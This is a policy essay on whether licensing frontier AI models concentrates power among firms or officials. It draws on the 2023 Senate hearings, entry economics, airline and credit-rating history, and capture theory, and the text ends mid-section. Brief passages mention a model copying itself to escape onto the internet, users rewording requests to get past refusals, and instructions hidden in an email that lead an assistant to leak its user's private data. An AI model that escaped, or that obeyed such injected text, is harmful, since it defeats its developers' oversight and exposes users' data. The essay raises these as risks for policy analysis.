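# Does licensing frontier AI concentrate power?

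## What AI licensing is and why critics say it concentrates power

An AI license is official permission that a developer must hold before training or releasing a model that the law covers. Airlines, banks, power stations and drug makers already work under similar rules. Since 2023, some legislators, AI companies and safety researchers have proposed extending these rules to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, hoping to stop dangerous models before they do damage. Critics object that licensing would concentrate power by leaving large decisions about a general-purpose technology to a few firms, a few officials, or both, with nobody else able to check them.

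### Licenses and their neighbors

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses the use of radio waves, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a license "an act of exclusion", since nobody may lawfully enter the business without one. A license also imposes duties. For example, the English Parliament began licensing pubs in 1552 to curb disorder, and it expected publicans to take responsibility for what happened in their pubs.

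Licensing bars developers from going ahead until officials approve. Other kinds of AI regulation, such as rules on registration, disclosure, audits or liability, impose duties but let a developer proceed without waiting for approval and hold it responsible later if it broke a rule.

Registration means telling a public body who you are and what you are building. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked roughly like this. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, lists among its measures reporting requirements for next-generation models and large computing clusters. A company that had filed its report could carry on training. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

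A disclosure duty requires the developer to inform the public too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the American examples, and Illinois legislators borrowed heavily from both, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three states now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

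Illinois went further and made audits mandatory. Its law, SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires leading developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to have an independent third party check each year whether they follow it. The auditor measures the company against the company's own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a developer can pass more easily by promising less. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

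Liability works through the courts after something has gone wrong. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer's carelessness led to such an event. The bill would also have required safety plans, but developers would not have needed official approval to release a model.

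Real proposals often mix these tools. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who championed licensing in 2023, told Axios that he envisioned something closer to a disclosure scheme, with some guardrails that a company must accept to get the license. A more recent bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license auditors instead of developers. Large developers would hire these private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to audit them (DLA Piper, 2026).

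### Hardware, training, release

A government can require a license when someone assembles the computing hardware for a frontier model, when a developer trains the model, and when the developer releases it. In Smith's example, Microsoft, which supplied the data centers, would need a license to host the training of frontier models there. OpenAI would need a second license to train a model in one of those approved centers and a third to offer the finished model to customers. A government could simplify this by granting one license at the start with conditions on every later step, or by requiring a license only at release and refusing it to any developer that had trained the model carelessly.

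A license required only for release would not cover a model that is stolen beforehand or used only inside the company that developed it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore suggests that licenses for development may be a useful complement. It cites the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before anyone may test them, and the US program that controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

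To require a license early, officials must decide who needs one before anybody knows what the model will be able to do, so they need a proxy. The usual one is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Compute is easy to count in principle, but it is a poor measure of danger. SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan report, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. A fixed threshold also comes to cover more and more developers who are nowhere near the frontier as computing gets cheaper. Legislators later tried to prevent this by amending SB 1047 to cover only models that cost at least $100 million in compute. The choice of threshold matters to the dispute about power because it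 determines which small developers have to ask permission.

A license at the point of release bears hardest on developers of open-weight models. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model without restriction. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others offer access only through a service, and decide who may use the model and for what. Proponents of release licenses attach conditions that suit the second group. Smith mentions monitoring what users type and what the model answers, and Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice. A developer can't do either once its weights are on the internet, so a license with such conditions may amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models even if the statute never mentions them.

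### The case for licensing in 2023

The idea of AI licensing reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Asked what he would do if he were king for a day, he proposed three measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. He would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. And he would require audits by independent experts as well as by the company and the agency.

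Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for what might come as the industry approached artificial general intelligence, not for current models. He wanted to exempt startups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the licensing threshold. He thought a threshold based on compute would be the easiest to write into law, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. Senator Lindsey Graham's comparison was the one people remembered. He likened AI licensing to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry who testified beside Altman, compared the scheme to drug approval, in which the maker has to show outside reviewers that the benefits outweigh the harms.

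Support widened over the following months. Axios reported that Microsoft had published a blueprint calling for a new agency to license "highly capable" models. In June, the executive director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body "to license AI software". In September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, released a one-page framework for an AI law through Blumenthal's office. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff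 would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators said were needed because of regulatory capture and the revolving door.

The framework set a much lower threshold for licensing than Altman's plan. It would have required licenses for models like GPT-4, which was already on the market, although Altman had said such models didn't need them.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest argument for treating frontier models differently from other software. The 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the paper notes that not all of them endorse every claim in it. The argument rests on three problems.

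The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that nobody can fully predict what a model will be able to do. Average performance improves smoothly as developers add data and compute, but particular skills sometimes appear suddenly, though some researchers dispute this. Users also keep finding new abilities after release. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably. If testers can miss a dangerous skill, a rule that applies only to models already known to be dangerous will take effect too late.

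The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably keep a released model from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users find wordings that get around the refusal. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read, to trick it into sending out its user's private data. Many skills are equally useful for good and bad purposes, which makes it hard to remove only the harmful uses.

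There is also the "proliferation problem". Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost far less, which meant many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms.

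Together the problems make a case for requiring permission first. A fine punishes a developer after the event, when people no regulator can reach may already have a dangerous model. Even so, the authors are hesitant about licensing. They put it last among three ways of enforcing safety standards, after voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that can impose fines. They think it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they warn that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also anticipate the objection about power. An agency that knows less than the companies it oversees is open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Even a well-staffed agency can strengthen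 incumbents, the firms already established when a rule takes effect. The authors propose subsidies for smaller developers and cooling-off periods for officials who leave to join the industry.

### The argument from concentration

Much of the early worry about concentrated power came from people who supported licensing. Marcus told the senators that a badly designed scheme could "keep out the little players" because only big companies could bear the burden, and he feared "technocracy combined with oligarchy". Blumenthal said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and that companies would outmaneuver an agency that lacked scientific expertise. Hawley told Axios that AI was likely to shift power to the biggest corporations in any case, and that a license only they could afford would defeat the purpose.

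Opponents of licensing take these worries further. Put together from the complaints of different critics, their argument has five premises:

1. Licensing leaves fewer developers at the frontier than there would otherwise be.
2. The licensing body bends to incumbents or to politicians.
3. People with full access to the strongest models gain power over people without it.
4. Concentrated control of those models makes abuse, coups or authoritarian rule likelier.
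5. The resulting harm is at least as large as the safety that licensing buys.

If all five hold, governments should not license frontier AI.

Wheeler's experience at the FCC is relevant to the first two claims. He writes in the Brookings essay that broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but that the industry got those expectations weakened or removed over the years. The licensees became quasi-monopolies, and their economic power became political power, which they used to protect themselves. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, centered a 2023 essay on the claim about access. He feared a world divided between those with the full models and everyone else.

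The premises do not all depend on one another. Training frontier models is so expensive that few firms can attempt it, with or without licensing; Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States. The claim that licensing reduces the number of firms must therefore be judged against an industry that is already small, and it may prove weak. Critics could still claim that officials can favor or punish the firms that remain. When Senator Cory Booker asked Altman about corporate concentration, Altman answered that fewer companies at the frontier are easier to watch, though there must be enough to give consumers a choice. Someone could also accept the first four premises and still support licensing, because she thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough, and a license effective enough, to outweigh those concerns.

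Two of Wheeler's objections to licensing are also in some tension. He says it would be anti-competitive, and that it would be impractical because free open-weight models are so easy to obtain and modify that "pirate AI" would spread much as pirate radio does. But if unlicensed models are good enough for most purposes, licensing shuts out fewer people and gives license holders less power over them. The objections are consistent only if licensed models are much better than the free ones.

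"Concentration" can also mean several things. Booker was thinking of firms, a handful of companies that affect everyone's lives. Power can also concentrate in the state, even when the market is competitive. A country could have forty licensed developers that compete hard for customers, yet none would dare to cross the government if they all feared losing their licenses. Within the state, power can concentrate in the executive when a president and his appointees decide which models may be released and neither the legislature nor the courts can effectively review the decision. Critics who fear this can point to the way American officials approved models in 2026. These problems need different remedies, which may conflict. Subsidies for small developers would help reduce concentration among firms but wouldn't stop a president from abusing the power to approve models. An agency strong enough to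 stand up to the largest companies would also give more power to whoever controls the government.

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a new agency to license the most capable models, and Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to do it. Smith, an analyst at the Rand Corporation, supports licenses across all three stages but warns that sprawling rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies. Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies, and IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that published open models, was hesitant to draw any line that let only a few firms continue cutting-edge research. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw LLaMA as an early warning. Wheeler wants behavioral standards and a new regulator for all AI providers, but no license. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large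 AI companies as organizations and leave open how strict the rules should be.

Some of these positions have changed. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was back before the Senate, stressing that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down. Hawley continued to push for federal oversight. In September 2025 he backed a bipartisan bill that would have the federal government evaluate advanced AI systems and the Energy secretary draw up a permanent framework, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

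### Where licensing stands in late 2026

No federal statute in the United States requires a license for frontier models, but developers wait for government approval anyway, which amounts to de facto licensing. Congress is considering whether to write something like it into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft of September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Three House and Senate proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would each place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model, and adds that the act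 would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A regulator in the Commerce Department would be under a secretary who serves at the president's pleasure, whereas the independent body that Blumenthal and Hawley had in mind in 2023 would have been outside the cabinet.

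## How a license requirement changes the number of developers

The case against licensing starts from the claim that it reduces the number of frontier developers. A firm enters a market when it expects to earn back the cost of entry. A license requirement can discourage entry by raising that cost, delaying earnings, or creating a risk that officials refuse the license and the firm earns nothing.

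### Cost, delay and doubt

Suppose a license requires every developer to keep a safety team, pay outside testers and retain lawyers, at a hypothetical cost of $50 million a year. That would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 50% for one that takes in $100 million. Much of this expense is a fixed cost, meaning it doesn't depend on how much the company sells. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes about as much effort for a thousand users as for a hundred million.

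While a developer waits for a license, it keeps paying its engineers and renting chips but can't sell the new model. An established company can cover these costs with income from its existing models, while a startup with no other model to sell has only its investors' money. If all developers wait equally long, the delay may not much shorten the time a model can sell before rivals replace it, because those rivals are delayed too. But the startup may still run out of money while it waits, and it falls behind its competitors if officials take longer to review an unfamiliar applicant.

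Uncertainty about approval also deters firms that must spend money before they learn the decision. If officials approve half of all applications, an approved applicant must earn at least twice the cost of entry, or the average applicant loses money. The potential loss depends on when the license is required. A developer refused before training loses little more than what it spent on preparations, while one refused at release may lose everything it spent on the model. If the developer can correct the fault and reapply, it is only delayed. A large company can offset one refusal with several approvals, which a company with only one model cannot do.

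### How many firms fit into a market

A standard economic model relates these deterrents to the number of firms. Buyers pay a price P = a − bQ, where Q is the total amount sold, a is the price at which sales fall to zero, and b is how much the price falls with each additional unit sold. Each firm pays F to enter the market and c for each unit it makes, and chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given what the others produce.

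With n identical firms, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1) above cost. Multiplying the two gives what a firm earns before it pays for entry, (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). New firms arrive as long as that sum covers F, so the number of firms is

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1,

rounded down to a whole number.

If (a − c)²/b is 100, each of n firms earns 100/(n + 1)² before the cost of entry. When entry costs 1, nine firms can cover it, because each earns exactly 1 and a tenth firm would push earnings below that. If a license raises the cost of entry to 4, only four firms can cover it. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Here the license raises the index from about 1,111 to 2,500 and doubles the margin above cost.

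Suppose instead that entry already costs 3.5, because the business needs expensive equipment. Four firms fit without any license. A license that adds 0.1 leaves the number at four and the index at 2,500. To drive out the fourth firm it would have to add more than 0.5, a seventh of the existing cost. The effect of a license therefore depends on its cost relative to what entry costs already. (A small addition can still matter if a firm is barely breaking even. Had entry cost 3.95 to begin with, the extra 0.1 would have removed a firm.)

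Unlike a fee, a risk of refusal threatens the whole investment. Suppose entry again costs 3.5, and officials approve four in five applications after the applicant has spent the money. A fourth firm that joins three licensed ones would earn 4 if approved, or 3.2 on average. That doesn't cover its costs, so it stays out. The risk has the same effect as raising the cost of entry from 3.5 to about 4.4, and it adds more when entry is more expensive.

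| Situation | Cost a firm must expect to recover | Firms | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap entry, no license | 1 | 9 | 1,111 |
| Cheap entry, license adds 3 | 4 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Expensive entry, no license | 3.5 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Expensive entry, license adds 0.1 | 3.6 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Expensive entry, one-in-five risk of refusal | about 4.4 | 3 | 3,333 |

The model treats firms and products as identical, but AI developers differ from one another, and so do their models. Even in the model, more firms are not always better for the economy. When entry costs 1, the combined gain to buyers and sellers is largest with four firms, because the other five that enter repeat the entry cost and add little output. But critics of licensing worry mostly about power, and for them the number of independent organizations able to build a frontier model matters in itself.

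### Web vendors, airlines and rating agencies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, became enforceable on May 25, 2018. Most websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video, and many of these vendors handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, with software that looked to each site like a visitor from France.

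Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, a drop of about 15%. The vendor concentration index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Sites mostly cut the smaller vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

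Johnson and colleagues compared the same sites before and after, because the law also applied to foreign sites with European visitors, which left no control group. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so another cause is unlikely. It is much less clear whether the effect would have lasted. By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and the overall index had returned to their original levels, and of the four largest categories only advertising remained more concentrated, by about 6%. The market had been growing anyway, and regulators fined nobody in it until the end of 2020, so sites may have learned that they could ignore the law.

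The GDPR resembles AI licensing only loosely, because no vendor needed a permit and an index of 146 indicates a market with a great many sellers. The study is better evidence about customers, who seem to prefer big suppliers when the law is uncertain. A bank choosing an AI model might do the same. This is a problem for critics who would replace licensing with lighter regulation to protect competition, because the GDPR favored the largest firms, at least briefly, without requiring a license.

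From 1938, an American airline needed a license from the Civil Aeronautics Board for each interstate route. According to *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014), existing carriers automatically received rights to the routes they already flew, while the board saw its task with other applicants as preventing "destructive competition". An airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor. The board never admitted a new carrier to the national, or "trunk", network. *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978) counts 79 applications since 1950 and no approvals. Mergers reduced the original sixteen trunk airlines to eleven by the late 1970s, although traffic had grown by around 15% a year.

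No airline had more than 20% of the national market, but passengers could choose only among the airlines that flew their route. In 1958, one carrier had at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the hundred busiest city pairs, and two carriers together had at least 90% on another 57.

The board didn't regulate flights within California, so their fares can be compared with regulated ones. In 1965 the lowest fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco was $11.43. The lowest fare from Boston to Washington, a route 59 miles longer, was $24.65 on the same kind of aircraft. One pair of routes proves little, but Borenstein and Rose also report a broader estimate by the economist Theodore Keeler. His cost model predicted the unregulated fares to within about 3%, and he used it to estimate that regulated fares in 1968 were 20% to nearly 100% above cost. The airlines didn't get rich from the higher fares,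 because they competed by adding flights and flew with many empty seats.

Congress ended the control of routes and fares in 1978 but kept the safety rules. New airlines proliferated, even though each still had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration that its aircraft and crews were fit to fly. A license that tests for safety can therefore coexist with plenty of entry, but one that lets officials decide whether the market needs another firm can keep newcomers out for forty years. An AI regulator would have a safety mandate, but tests of AI models are far less settled than tests of aircraft, and vague tests give officials some of the discretion that the CAB had.

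Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, are closer to AI in another way, because there were only a few of them before any license existed. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of the bonds they held, so it had to specify whose ratings counted. It created a category of recognized agencies and immediately included the three main ones, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the list. An agency outside it could still publish ratings, but banks and insurers could not use them to satisfy their regulators, so a company issuing bonds had little reason to seek a rating from that agency.

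White (2003), in *The SEC's Other Problem*, told Congress that the SEC added only four rating agencies to the original three up to 1992, without ever stating its criteria. By the end of 2000, mergers had brought the number back to the original three. Mercatus Center's *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization Standard* reports average returns on assets of 37% at Moody's and 39% at Standard & Poor's from 2000 through 2004, compared with less than 10% in competitive industries, and attributes the difference to the barrier to entry.

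Some of this concentration surely has other causes. White notes that the number of major agencies had stayed between three and five since the 1920s. Investors prefer to follow a few familiar rating scales, and a reputation takes years to build. The SEC later let more agencies in, and by the end of 2023 there were ten. Yet the largest three still accounted for 94% of all outstanding ratings, according to the SEC (2025). Their share was lower in some specialties, at 59% for insurance companies and 67% for asset-backed securities. Britain, which has its own registration system, has a similar result. FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* puts the concentration index at 2,843, where anything above 2,500 counts as highly concentrated. These figures could mean that the business tends toward a few firms whatever the rules are, or that decades of official recognition gave the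 incumbents a lead that opening the market could not undo.

### The frontier was small already

Supporters of licensing reply that chips and capital already keep nearly everyone away from the AI frontier, so a license would exclude few additional firms. Cost estimates support this argument as far as license fees and paperwork are concerned. Using data up to July 2026, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The full cost of developing a model is much higher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and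 unreleased models.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That includes the cost of research and of serving customers. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build, but a developer can rent one instead.

No American developer has yet applied for a statutory license for a frontier model, so any estimate of the cost of complying with one is a guess. The hypothetical $50 million a year would be 1% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If an entry cost of 3.5 in the model represents that $5 billion, the harmless addition of 0.1 represents about $140 million. A license would have to be extraordinarily expensive for its price alone to remove one of the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count.

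The existing concentration can still do harm. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski says that a new frontier model costs billions once everything is included. He proposes a shared research commons able to work at the frontier, with public and philanthropic money and contributions from companies. He already sees a "permissioned frontier", in which private companies give the permission. Refusing to license would not end this situation, which licensing did not create.

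The reply is weaker for companies just behind the leaders. Denain and Wu also examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Over twelve months MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai $216 million. A $50 million license would add more than a third to MiniMax's research computing costs and nearly a quarter to Z.ai's. Developers like these can save on experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. They read published research, study how the leading models behave and sometimes train on those models' output.

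If followers catch up that way, they should devote a larger share of their budget to final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share was about 23%, but Z.ai's was 12%, close to OpenAI's 10%, and three companies are too few to confirm or rule this out. Still, any company that joins the frontier cheaply will probably be a follower of this kind, which is also the kind a fixed cost would deter.

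Entry could also get cheaper. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay, points out that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In the model above, a license that costs 0.4 excludes nobody when entry costs 3.5. If the cost of entry falls to 1, the same license reduces the number of firms the market can support from nine to seven. So a license requirement could have no effect on competition when Congress passes it and a noticeable effect ten years later. So far, though, only older capabilities have become cheaper to reach, while the cost of staying at the frontier has kept rising.

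High entry costs also don't protect developers from the risk of refusal. A developer that has spent $5 billion on a model and faces a one-in-five chance of a final refusal stands to lose $1 billion on average, twenty times the yearly compliance bill. These figures are illustrative, and outright refusals might be rare, with most applicants able to fix the problem and reapply. Even so, pointing out that the industry is already concentrated addresses only the complaint that licenses cost too much to obtain. Developers and their investors may still be unable to predict what officials will decide.

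### Exempting the small

Lawmakers can try to protect small developers by requiring a license only above a threshold. This works well against fixed costs if the threshold is high enough. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of all the models MiniMax released in 2025 cost less than a quarter of its $141 million, so the company would have stayed far below the $100 million threshold in the amended SB 1047.

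A fixed compute threshold becomes less selective over time. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections rely on outside estimates of training compute, and they count models, not developers; one developer may release several.

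Legislators could raise the threshold regularly or define it relative to the best current models. Developers behind the frontier would then remain exempt, which is good for competition, but they would stay exempt even after their models acquired the abilities that had made the leaders' models seem dangerous enough to license. Similarly, according to the 2023 essay, a compute threshold would help for a few years at most. Any threshold that spares small developers the cost of a license also exempts cheap but capable models.

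A threshold can also discourage growth. A developer just below it would have to bear the whole cost of a license if its next model were slightly larger, so it may prefer to stay small or sell itself to a company that already has a license. Tiered duties, which the FRONTIER Act would use, make this jump smaller by increasing obligations as a developer grows. The cost then behaves more like c in the model than like F, and a small firm no longer pays far more per customer than a large one. Tiers work better for expenses that grow with a company, such as monitoring how customers use its models, than for dangerous-capability tests, because the cost of a thorough test doesn't depend on the developer's size.

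Airlines had a version of this arrangement, in which the CAB licensed smaller "local service" airlines beside the trunk carriers, mostly for routes that fed passengers into the main network. Ascik counts 86 new airlines of all kinds since 1938, but the local service carriers still had less than 10% of domestic passenger traffic in 1978 because the board decided which routes they could fly. Small AI developers, by contrast, could cross a compute threshold whenever they could afford to, as long as the licensing body then approved them.

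Once a developer reaches the threshold for needing a license, its ability to enter the market depends on what it has to prove. In 1997 the SEC proposed written criteria for recognizing rating agencies, but it never adopted them. One criterion would have required an agency to be widely accepted already by the main users of ratings. White called this a "Catch 22", because few users had reason to pay attention to an agency without official recognition. An AI license that required a record of operating frontier models safely would put newcomers in the same position, even if the exemptions below the threshold were generous.

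## How a licensing body can come to serve the firms it licenses

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Most of his colleagues assumed instead that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and sometimes do it badly. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the national network for forty years. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but his article became the standard source for the idea.

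### Small groups with much at stake

Stigler argues that industries get regulation from politicians in exchange for votes, campaign money and practical help. Cash subsidies are less useful to an industry because they attract new firms that then share the money. Control over entry keeps the gains among existing firms, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it. For example, interstate truckers needed a federal license from the 1930s. The number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although trucks were carrying far more freight.

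Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule raises the profits of five companies by $200 million each a year and costs 100 million customers $12 each. The customers lose $1.2 billion in total, more than the $1 billion the companies gain. But each company can sensibly spend millions on lobbyists, while no customer will spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $12. A small group can also more easily make its members share the cost of a campaign, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

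In Stigler's theory, a trade has more difficulty getting licensing passed when the people it would hurt are also organized. He found that states with many livestock relative to their rural population were later to license veterinarians, presumably because farmers resisted. A frontier AI license would also face organized opponents, such as venture capital firms, developers of open-weight models and large business customers. By Stigler's reasoning, AI incumbents should therefore find it harder than most trades to get a barrier through Congress. The danger of capture may be greater once a licensing body is setting test procedures and deadlines that few outsiders follow.

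Stigler's statistics were weak. He compared the dates at which states began to license eleven occupations, and he conceded that the results were "not robust", since more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant. A later retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of Stigler's argument, summarized in Conversable Economist (2022), that rules that improve safety on balance can still favor large firms. Drug makers must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which big companies can afford more easily, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. If Peltzman is right, an AI licensing body could make models safer and protect incumbents at the same time.

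### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, found to his surprise that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly regulations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported them because they sold more liquor when the legal shops were shut. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law.

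In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in technology startups, applied the story to AI in an essay section headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). He moved the story to the Prohibition era (Fortune, 2023). In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives of large AI companies, who would profit if the government protected them from startups and open-source competitors.

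R Street, a free-market think tank, explains why incumbents might want protection from competition. Five or six companies have taken turns leading the industry, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80% since 2023. Incumbents have also already paid to set up lobbying operations, which gives them an advantage over companies that don't exist yet.

The story explains how good people can come to support a bad rule, but it can't show that a particular rule is bad. Sunday closing laws may have reduced drinking even though bootleggers liked them. The story also applies to opposition to rules. Investors in AI startups profit when there are no rules, and people who sincerely believe in open science give them a respectable argument. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors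 whose accusations of capture suit their own interests, and they cite Andreessen among the examples.

### Expertise and test data

Wei and colleagues say that capture has occurred only if industry influence produced a policy that harms the public, so a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them. Rules that are too weak can count as capture, as can rules that keep out competitors.

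They tested these ideas in interviews with 17 experts or groups of experts in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think American AI policy was captured. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three said that barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI, so the interviews are evidence about how companies influence lawmakers. A licensing body would face some of the same pressures and some new ones.

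A licensing body's greatest weakness would probably be a lack of knowledge. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it would prefer not to disclose. If officials can't design their own tests, they have to ask the developers which tests make sense. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper, argues that fast innovation, gaps in information and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to regulatory capture.

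In nine of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies manage what policymakers learn. One example was OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by Asawa and Gonzalez, describes the same problem for outside evaluators. The companies choose who may examine a model and when, what the evaluators may study, and how much they may publish.

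A license could improve on this arrangement because officials could withhold approval until they received the data, but they would still need people who could interpret it.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for a related form of capture, in which companies send an agency more technical material than its staff can judge. They collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others sent to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After controlling for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and more law.

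This is reassuring about public comments, but licensing decisions would probably depend more on private meetings and confidential test results. The study also does not measure whether officials believed the sources it counts.

### Staff and standards

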